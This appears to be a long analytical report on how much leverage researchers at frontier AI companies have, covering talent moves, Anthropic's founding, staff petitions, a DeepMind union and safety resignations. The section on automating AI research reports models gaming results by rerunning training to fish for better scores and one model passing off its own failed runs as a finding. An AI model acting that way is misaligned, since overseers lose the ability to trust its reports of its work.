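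The cost of starting again, F, depends on what the researchers do next. Moving to another developer costs them little and may even make them richer. Founding a rival is much harder. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in its first round in 2025. Frontier Voices, an anonymous compilation of news and interviews, says the company later held talks at a $50 billion valuation. The editors who left *NeuroImage* were accepting submissions at their new journal within about a month.

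The last term, C, is the harm that staff could avoid by leaving once the company has gone ahead. An editor who resigns over weak papers avoids most of the harm, because they are no longer associated with the papers. An AI researcher who fears that a model could cause a catastrophe faces the same danger after resigning, and escapes only the feeling of having contributed to it. C may therefore be smaller in a safety dispute than the strength of people's fears suggests.

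| | Journal | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner keeps | The name, the archive and the place on ranking lists | The weights, computers, customers and brand |
| What leavers take | Much of the reputation, and some of the authors | Know-how |
| Easiest way to leave | Stop editing and keep a university salary | Take a job at another developer |
| Founding a rival | A university press or charity can host it cheaply | Costs billions of dollars |
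| Owner's gain from refusing | About $1.1 million a year at *NeuroImage* | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars for each month of delay avoided |
| When the loss starts to hurt | Within weeks, as manuscripts pile up | When the next model is late or worse than its rivals |

### Where the leavers go

Google lost two of its best-known AI researchers in the same week in June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and two more Gemini researchers soon followed him there. The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026) reports that a quarter of researchers leaving Google DeepMind now join Anthropic, although a newsletter's count is only a rough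 guide.

Money probably explains most of these moves better than protest. Google pays largely in shares of a company already worth more than $4 trillion, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer pre-listing shares that might rise much further. Business Insider gave this explanation, as summarized in Chinese by 凤凰网科技's *谷歌为何突然流失多位AI人才？* (2026).

Google may well have suffered from losing researchers. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) noted that Google's models no longer held the top places on leaderboards and that it was releasing them more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI company cannot rely on its old reputation for as long as a publisher can, because leaderboards change within days of a new release, while lists of approved journals change every few years. But by December Google's Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models. The people who left may have done part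 of the work on it, so it is too early to judge how much Google lost.

Other developers gained the researchers Google lost, so the industry still had the same people building the same kind of model. The editors who left *NeuroImage* made a difference to the authors who followed them, because the new journal charged less than half the old fee. A researcher who moves between AI companies makes a comparable difference only if the new employer is more careful than the old one.

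Researchers who want to change the whole industry can leave one company without giving up much, so their threat to leave is credible, but another company then gets their skills. If they refuse to work for any frontier developer, none of those companies gets their skills, but they give up most of the pay and much of the most interesting work in their field. Employers know that few people are likely to do that, so this threat is less credible.

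Easy movement between companies could still improve their conduct if they had to compete for cautious staff. If many researchers would accept lower pay at a careful company, a careless one would have to pay more for the same people. There is little sign of this in recent hiring. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned his staff that more and more recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission. If that is happening at the developer best known for talking about safety, it is probably happening elsewhere too.

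### Anthropic's founding

Dario Amodei was one of the main people behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that made OpenAI well known. At the end of 2020 he left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021.

Safety was only one of their motives for leaving. According to Frontier Voices, Amodei doubted that OpenAI had "a real and serious conviction" about safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* also describes a personal conflict, in which Amodei tried to keep Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, away from the language model projects and repeatedly felt passed over, for example when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Disputes over editors also tend to mix principle with control, so the mixture here is not unusual.

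The group could take an unusually large share of OpenAI's know-how because it included the people who had led the work on OpenAI's most important models. Founding a rival also cost much less in 2021 than it does now.

*Is there an analysis of the common consideration...*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the main argument that splitting a developer in this way is harmful. According to this argument, former colleagues become competitors, so both groups hurry towards more powerful AI and put less effort into safety than into making their models more capable. Safety research outside the companies does not speed up to match. The anonymous poster could also think of arguments against this view.

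The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 supports this argument. Hao and Warzel (2023) reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* that OpenAI's leaders heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told their staff to launch one within weeks. Anthropic had finished an early version of its model, Claude, that summer and held it back. Amodei has said that the company did not want to speed up the race, but its existence seems to have done so anyway.

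Defenders of the split start from a different assumption. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic's thesis is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful developers take part, so they should stay at the frontier, where their example will pull rivals into a "race to the top" on safety. Being at the frontier also brings in money for safety research and makes governments more willing to listen to the company.

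Some evidence supports the race to the top. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and outside evaluators had also been promoting the idea. Anthropic's example probably helped, but rivals might have adopted frameworks without it. The frameworks are also voluntary, so critics worry they reassure the public more than they restrain the companies. Dubach thinks the first half of the thesis is holding up well and the second is in trouble.

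Much depends on what would have happened if the group had stayed. A single OpenAI with all of these researchers might have had a longer lead over its rivals, and a company with a long lead can pause for more testing without being overtaken. But it might instead have used the lead to go faster, with no competitor for dissatisfied staff to join. Nobody can settle this from the public record. The founding clearly gave cautious researchers another employer and probably sped up competition, but it is much less clear that it made OpenAI more careful.

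As MDPI did, Anthropic may have come to resemble its founders' old employer. The compiler of Frontier Voices believes that Amodei's company now makes "the same pragmatic trade-offs he once rejected".

### How hard researchers are to replace

The most sought-after researchers are very hard to replace, judging by what companies pay for them. Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found a start-up, and about three years later Google paid roughly $2.7 billion in a licensing deal that brought him back. The price included rights to the start-up's technology, so Google would have paid less for him alone. He left again after about 20 months.

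Money does not always keep people for long. 新智元 reports that Thinking Machines lost four of its co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving because she was exhausted. Two days later, she was reported to have joined OpenAI to lead research on using AI to improve AI. New developers evidently struggle to keep their founders, so a company founded on safety concerns is a less reliable refuge than it might seem.

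A company depends on some people more than others. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Denain, Kwon and Ho at the research group Epoch AI, divides a frontier developer's research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. The tasks include watching training runs for problems, repairing large computer clusters and keeping the model available to customers. A company would notice within hours if nobody kept the model available. It might take months to notice the absence of the people who choose which experiments to run, though losing them could do more damage.

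Safety researchers have the least power to hurt a company by refusing to work, because it can release a model without them and may even release it sooner. The company would lose much more if the people who train the models and run the computers also refused. Organisers therefore need to persuade colleagues who may be less worried about safety than they are.

### How much of the work AI can do

Researchers would also lose power if AI could do their jobs. AI already does most of the coding. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, wrote that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier developers now write code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly use them to test and check it too. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a good view of the subject but also a commercial interest in it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is rising rapidly.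 The newsletter Latent Space reported that when GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described it as the automated research intern he had wanted.

Research involves more than coding. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two leading models 3,000 hours each on AI chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. The benchmark was a method recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

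Both models also overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that relied on such work would need people to check it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. The agents received the central question of an unpublished research paper, and the paper's authors graded their work. The agents did all the engineering without help but fell short on the research.

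Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65% of the criteria by which Epoch would judge an employee. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch had handed one task, making basic charts, to AI.

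Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, well above October's best score. The models still reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings.

These results show that AI cannot yet replace a good researcher, but that may soon change. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an outside evaluator, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at AI research and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. Epoch's staff also do a different job from people who train frontier models, and a model can be useful to a developer long before it does the work as well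 as an employee.

Partial automation may not weaken researchers' bargaining power much. Suppose 100 researchers spend 60% of their time writing code and 40% deciding what to try and checking the results. If AI takes over all the coding, 40 people can do the work that used to take 100, so the company could lose 60 of them and keep its old pace. But if its rivals have the same tools and keep all their researchers, those researchers can spend all their time deciding and checking, and do two and a half times as much research as before. The company would then fall far behind.

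In that example, each researcher still contributes 1% of the company's progress. The share would be smaller if a shortage of computers, rather than of people, held up experiments, and the scale of spending on computing suggests that it often does. The share would fall almost to zero if AI could also do the deciding and checking.

Researchers who mainly write code are therefore probably losing leverage already, but those whose judgement companies rely on are probably losing much less. If AI takes over that judgement too, a refusal that would hurt a company in 2026 might hardly affect it a few years later, so researchers who intend to use their leverage have reason to do it early.

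### Who stays behind

Refusing to work for a company may make it less careful. Suppose 30 of its 100 researchers are cautious, meaning they would object to a risky release, and 20 of those 30 leave. The company hires 20 replacements, four of whom are cautious, so it now has 14 cautious researchers. It has as many staff as before but fewer people who would raise problems in meetings, refuse to sign off a test or start a petition. If a petition needed 25 signatures to succeed, the cautious researchers could no longer supply them.

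The loss is hard to avoid in this example, because the company would get back to 30 cautious researchers only if all 20 replacements were cautious. The loss could be larger if news of the departures puts off cautious applicants in particular. If only 5% of the replacements are cautious, the company ends up with 11 cautious researchers.

Supporters of refusal reply that it can also deter recruits in general. If the company could fill only ten of the 20 vacancies, it would have 90 researchers and would fall behind fully staffed rivals, which would give it a reason to change its conduct. But it would still have only 12 cautious researchers, so this reply depends on outside pressure replacing the internal pressure it had lost. The moves out of Google also suggest that a company offering valuable shares will not easily run short of applicants.

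People who leave can also warn the public. A critic who gives up valuable shares to speak freely is more convincing than one who keeps them. Departures can also weaken the company's legitimacy, because a developer can point to the respected safety researchers it employs when governments or customers ask whether it is careful. Its legitimacy suffers only if outsiders notice the loss, and the company can give replacements the same job titles. Few outsiders could tell whether the replacements were as independent.

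The selection objection also assumes that cautious staff influence decisions while they remain. If the company ignored all 30 of them, little influence is lost when 20 leave, and those 20 no longer help it build more powerful models. Staff who think they have prevented bad decisions have good reason to stay, but the higher pay for staying may lead them to overestimate their influence.

The effect also depends on where the researchers go. Suppose a second company also has 100 researchers, 30 of them cautious, and it hires the 20 who left. It now has 50 cautious researchers out of 120, while the first has 14 out of 100. If the greatest danger comes from whichever company is ahead, this could make everyone safer, because the more careful company has gained skilled people. If the greatest danger comes from the least careful company, the move has increased it.

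A threat that succeeds avoids the problem, because nobody has to leave. In the first example, if the 20 researchers threatened to resign and the company gave way, it would keep all 30 of its cautious staff. If it refused and they carried out the threat, it would end up with 14. With a one in two chance of success, the expected number is 22, and with a one in four chance it is 18. The researchers have to weigh that loss against what they are asking for. Losing half of the company's cautious staff might be worth it to win a lasting right for outside evaluators to test every model, but may not be worth it to delay a single release.

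## Staff petitions and threats to quit at AI companies

In 2018 Google gave up a military contract after a staff petition. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit, and the directors gave in within two days. But neither dispute was about testing a model or delaying its release, and the petitions of 2026 achieved much less.

### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began supplying AI software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. Many employees learned of the contract only later, and in April 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel it and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. More than 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 staff eventually signed. The signers did not threaten to quit, but about a dozen employees resigned over the contract.

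Nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed the feature.

Google defended Maven at first. On 1 June 2018 it told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. A week later it published AI principles and pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles still allowed other work for armed forces, so staff got the contract ended but only part of the policy they had asked for.

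Google gave up little by making this concession. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, when the company's yearly revenue was $111 billion, although managers hoped it would lead to much larger contracts. Google could also let the contract expire rather than break it.

The pledge seems to have restrained Google for a while. In October 2018 the company withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. But it also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have withdrawn anyway. By 2022 it was one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge it had made in 2018 from its website.

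Employees could not enforce the pledge, because Google had written the principles itself and could rewrite them. Wiley could similarly return to choosing the *European Law Journal*'s editors after its 2018 concession. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and according to Computer Weekly, the US military has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war. The signers changed Google's conduct for several years but did not stop Maven.

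### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Investors pressed the board over the weekend to bring Altman back, but on Sunday night it refused and named another interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered to hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

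On Monday, OpenAI employees sent the board a letter threatening to join the new group at Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and then resigned. Microsoft had assured the signers that it had jobs for all of them. About 600 people signed within hours, and the total soon passed 700 of some 770 employees. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman.

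Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors left the board. Investors and customers, as well as staff, had been threatening to abandon the company. But the board had held out against investors all weekend and gave in about two days after the staff joined in, so the staff's letter probably decided the outcome.

The result has lasted. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 and was still chief executive in 2026. The directors who had dismissed him could not later undo the concession the way Google undid its pledge, because only one of them had kept a seat.

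### Why the threat worked

More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed the letter threatening to quit. OpenAI could have replaced a tenth of its staff, but no company could have quickly replaced nine tenths. The number of signers also protected them from punishment. A company can punish 20 people for signing a letter, but dismissing this many would have caused the same loss of staff they were threatening.

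Microsoft's offer removed the main obstacle to leaving together. In Cumming's account, a press does the same when it promises in advance to host a successor journal. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computers and held a broad licence to its technology, so employees who moved could have continued much of the same work. Researchers who leave a frontier developer normally cannot do that.

The threat may have been partly a bluff. Some employees later told Business Insider that few of them had wanted to work at Microsoft and that they had felt pressure to sign. But the directors could not know how many employees would stay if the board rejected the demands. Even if only half of the signers had left, OpenAI would have lost about 45% of its staff.

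The demand was also simple. The directors could meet it with a few votes, and everyone could see whether they had met it, so nobody had to trust them to keep a promise.

Employees also had a strong financial reason to sign. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and their shares would lose most of that value if the company collapsed. Employees who disagreed about Altman's conduct could therefore still want the dispute to end.

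OpenAI's board had less reason to resist its staff than a publisher usually has to resist its editors. When editors leave Elsevier, the company can keep the policy that drove them away and still profit from it. OpenAI's directors had a duty to the organisation's mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit, which they could not pursue without staff. In a mass departure, they would have lost much of what they hoped to gain by dismissing Altman, and the researchers would have moved to a company the directors did not control.

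The letter therefore shows that employees can defeat the people with legal control over a frontier developer, but it did not make the developer more cautious. The staff removed directors who had tried to discipline the chief executive. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Even so, future directors who want to overrule a popular chief executive on safety will know that the staff may side with the executive.

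### Military contracts in 2026

Employees at Google and OpenAI organised again in early 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use AI for any lawful purpose and was pressing other developers to agree. Employees of both companies signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to refuse as Anthropic had.

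The letter gained signers quickly. The Decoder counted nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total above 200 on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 on 10 March. Some employees of the rival companies also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. More than 100 Google AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had spoken in favour of Anthropic's position.

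The title refers to a problem the companies faced. Each could fear that if it refused, a competitor would take the contract. Suppose signing is worth 10 to a company if its rival refuses and 6 if its rival also signs. A company that refuses alone loses 5 because the government punishes it, and if both refuse, neither gains or loses anything. Signing is then better by 10 if the rival refuses and by 11 if the rival signs. Each company would therefore sign whatever it expected the other to do, even if both would rather that neither had to.

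Employees could change this by lowering each company's payoff from signing, which in the example would have to fall by more than 11. They could also persuade the leaders to promise each other that neither would sign, but a company could gain by breaking such a promise. The employees who signed the petition did not threaten to quit or stop work, so they did little to make signing worse for the companies beyond causing embarrassment and hurting morale.

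The Pentagon punished Anthropic by telling the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products and by labelling it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and Google agreed to similar ones in April.

OpenAI made a partial concession after its deal with the Pentagon angered staff and led some customers to boycott ChatGPT. At least one senior employee left. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He adds that OpenAI has published only part of the contract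 and that other clauses might weaken the guarantee. Customers and employees objected at the same time, so it is impossible to say how much of the change the staff achieved.

Google made no concessions to employees who opposed its deal with the Pentagon. Close to 600 signed a letter against the deal when the news leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. The company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to. Its contract states that the Pentagon should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the government. According to Bullock, Google must also remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use the government wants. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that he had spent two months trying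 to prevent the deal.

| Action | Signers | Share of staff | Stated threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 | 5% | None | Google let the contract end and made a pledge, which it dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI, dismissal of Altman, 2023 | More than 700 | Over 90% | Move to Microsoft | The board reinstated Altman, who still runs the company |
| Google and OpenAI, joint letter, 2026 | Nearly 900 | Under 1% | None | Both companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI promised changes |
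| Google, Pentagon deal, 2026 | About 1,000 | 0.5% | None | Google kept the deal |

The 2026 percentages are based on about 190,000 employees at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. They may understate the pressure on Google, because the signers would matter much more if most of them worked on Gemini. But Google gave way in 2018 when only 5% of its staff had signed, so the number of signatures alone doesn't explain the difference between the two years.

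Former and current employees told the reporter Nolan that staff had lost influence as companies across the industry laid people off and hoped that AI might replace engineers. Laura Nolan (not the reporter), who resigned from Google over Maven, said that the company had learned from that dispute and closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the Pentagon deal or the letter against it, because Google had never clearly announced the deal to staff.

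These witnesses were critics of the deal, but their account of the mailing lists explains why fewer people signed. The greater risk of refusing probably matters at least as much. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract and the Pentagon did not punish it. In 2026 it would have been refusing terms that most of its competitors had accepted, with Anthropic's treatment as a warning. OpenAI's partial retreat suggests that pressure could still work on a company whose customers were paying attention.

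### A union at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's staff in London have gone beyond letters. In May 2026 members of the Communication Workers Union there asked Google to recognise that union and another, Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 employees. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports four demands:

- an end to the use of Google AI by the US and Israeli militaries;
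- the return of the weapons and surveillance pledge;
- an independent ethics oversight body;
- a right for each employee to refuse work on a project for moral reasons.

The union said that 98% had backed the request for recognition in a vote of its members. Google pointed out that the staff as a whole had not voted. Some of the demands had already been made in 2024, when nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the unit, asked for an end to military use and for a new oversight body.

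The campaign also included plans for "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. For staff who care about safety, striking could have advantages over quitting. Strikers would keep their jobs and go back to work if Google conceded, so the company could recover almost everything it was losing. They could also strike again if Google broke its word, whereas people who had quit would have to rely on those who stayed.

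A strike in London alone might not delay a model by much, because Google also develops Gemini in the United States and other countries. It would have more effect if the strikers included specialists whom nobody elsewhere could replace, or if colleagues abroad refused to cover for them. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori stopped working, using sick leave and holiday, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Her absence made no visible difference, and she resigned in October.

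In May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presents the talks as a historic first. Reuters noted that they delayed a legal process that could force Google to recognise the unions. In a statement quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), Google described the recognition request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday".

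Google's description matters because a union that wins recognition through the legal process gains the right to bargain over only those three subjects. Google could then refuse to discuss military contracts or an oversight body. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that DeepMind is already making this argument. Steinhorn's newsletter is sympathetic to the union, but the argument fits the legislation. To win their other demands, the staff would have to make it damaging for Google to refuse them.

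By December the staff were expecting a ballot of about 1,200 people. The union needs more votes for recognition than against, and the organisers hope that more than half of the staff will take part. They told Steinhorn that DeepMind had avoided layoffs for years because it was worried about losing people, which suggests that a threat to withhold work could influence the company. Liguori said that AI systems need continuous maintenance and that companies "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think a strike was close.

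Google has also opened its British offices, including its main site at King's Cross, to recruiters from a third union, Prospect. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces, so it is not a sign that Google was yielding to its staff.

### When the demand is for more caution

Staff who ask for slower or more careful development may lose money if they succeed. In an invented example, an employee has $3 million of company shares. If a crisis like OpenAI's threatened two thirds of their value, signing a letter to end it could save her $2 million. If she instead petitioned for six more months of testing, and the delay cut the value of the shares by 5%, success would cost her $150,000. She would have to care a good deal about the testing to want the petition to succeed.

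The cost also falls on colleagues who do not sign. Researchers who ignored the Cost of Knowledge pledge could still publish wherever they liked, and the signers could not make them worse off. But an employee who thinks the extra testing is pointless would lose the same 5% if the petition succeeded, so he has a reason to argue against it. A demand for caution can divide a staff that would unite to save the company, and the leaders can cite that division when they refuse.

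Owning shares can also give staff a financial reason to be cautious. If a disaster would make the shares worthless, the employee in the example would gain financially from a delay for more testing that cut the chance of disaster by more than five percentage points. Staff have less financial reason to want more testing when an accident would mainly harm people outside the company, or when they expect a rival to cause the accident if their own company does not.

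Petitions at Google in 2026 suggest that people sign more readily when their own interests are at stake. In July, union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections to Pichai and three other executives. It had 4,500 signatures (ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026)), more than four times as many as the petition against the Pentagon deal. The comparison is rough, because unions organised the later petition and many employees had not heard of the earlier one. Employees also risked little money by opposing the Pentagon deal, so a petition that threatened the value of everyone's shares would probably get even fewer signatures.

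A rival's job offer would also help less in a dispute over safety. OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back or, failing that, to keep working with him, and Microsoft could offer them jobs with him. Staff who wanted a dangerous model delayed would gain little from moving to a company that was no more careful, and their employer would know this.

Employees would also find it harder to tell whether the company had kept its word. OpenAI's staff only had to see who was chief executive. If a company promised more thorough testing, most employees would have to rely on the few colleagues who ran the tests, and a company that hides a military contract from its staff could also hide test results.

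Some DeepMind organisers still expect worries about AI's dangers to bring workers together. One told Steinhorn that employees in the United States care more about AI's risk to humanity's survival than about military contracts, and that this might start a union movement there. The same organiser said that some Anthropic staff were becoming interested in organising, partly out of concern about how the company is governed. These are one person's impressions of other workplaces. No union at a frontier developer has yet made model testing or release dates its main demand.

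In July 2026, staff at AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow AI development, but they addressed it to the US government. They also wanted international coordination on those tools, according to Fortune (2026). If the government slowed every company at once, the financial problem would be smaller, because no company would fall behind and an employee's shares would probably lose less value than if her company slowed down alone. Slower progress could still reduce what investors would pay for the whole industry.

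The signers had reason to think that the US government could delay a model. In the two months before the letter, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune reported that the government made these decisions with few rules and little explanation. Still, the government held back models from two frontier developers, which no staff petition is known to have done.

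## Resignations over safety and the public warnings that follow

Employees who want governments to slow AI development can also try to persuade the public, and some have quit their jobs to do so. Losing one researcher hardly delays a frontier developer's next model. But outsiders tend to believe a critic who gives up a salary to speak, so a resignation can lead customers, governments and remaining staff to put pressure on the company.

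### What a resignation tells outsiders

Suppose that 20 of 100 AI companies take serious risks, but outsiders don't know which ones. An employee who sees such risks has a 10% chance of resigning publicly. At a careful company the chance is only 1%, because few people give up a good job over a mild worry. With one employee at each company, we would expect two public resignations at the risky companies and 0.8 at the careful ones. An outsider who hears of one should think it 71% likely (2 / 2.8) that the company is taking serious risks. If employees gave up nothing by resigning, and 5% of those at careful companies did it too, the figure would fall to 33% (2 / 6).

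Real companies employ thousands of people, which makes each resignation a much weaker signal. At the same rates, a careful company with 3,000 staff would still have about 30 public resignations. Outsiders therefore learn more from how many people leave, what they were in a position to know, and whether colleagues who stayed agree with them.

Even a convincing warning can fail for several reasons. The researcher who resigned may have signed away the right to criticise the company, or few people may notice the news. Those who do notice may not know what to ask for, and if they do know, the company or legislature that could grant it may refuse.

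### OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of very advanced AI remained. He said those who left had not coordinated their departures.

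Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred people who signed it from ever criticising the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, in his case worth about $1.7 million. After Vox reported these terms in mid-May, Altman said he was embarrassed by the equity clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

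This was a real reversal, and former employees helped cause it by giving a journalist documents that showed what the company had done. OpenAI also had little to gain from resisting. Every current employee might leave one day, so they all had a personal interest in the outcome, and dropping the clause didn't delay any model. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them.

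The reversal made it easier to criticise AI companies but did not change how OpenAI tested or released models. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, asked for more in an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted AI companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
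- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- a culture of open criticism;
- no retaliation against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The fourth asked companies to give up control over their secrets, and none of them accepted the full list.

OpenAI did change one safety practice that year. It set up a safety committee in late May, with Altman as a member. In September Altman left the committee, which became an independent body of directors with the power to delay a release. The departures probably contributed, but US senators had also been questioning the company, so we can't say how much they mattered.

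### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) noted that he did not explain exactly why he was leaving. His letter also did not make clear what Anthropic should do differently.

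In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in the New York Times, according to 10News' *AI safety shake-up*. She objected to OpenAI's testing of advertisements in ChatGPT, a decision about how the company made money rather than how it tested its models for danger. Neither resignation is known to have changed a safety practice.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff did not understand the stakes, while Anthropic's staff did but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to be careful. He also wrote that executives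 expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press.

Coxon gave up shares as well as pay. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he kept his equity in OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was also leaving the industry, so no rival would benefit from his skills.

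His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), and the first had about 170 million views within ten days. Leike's resignation post had 6.1 million views and Sharma's had roughly one million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our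 lives'*). The software blogger paddo argues in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that the posts spread widely because of these replies, since companies had stayed silent when earlier employees left.

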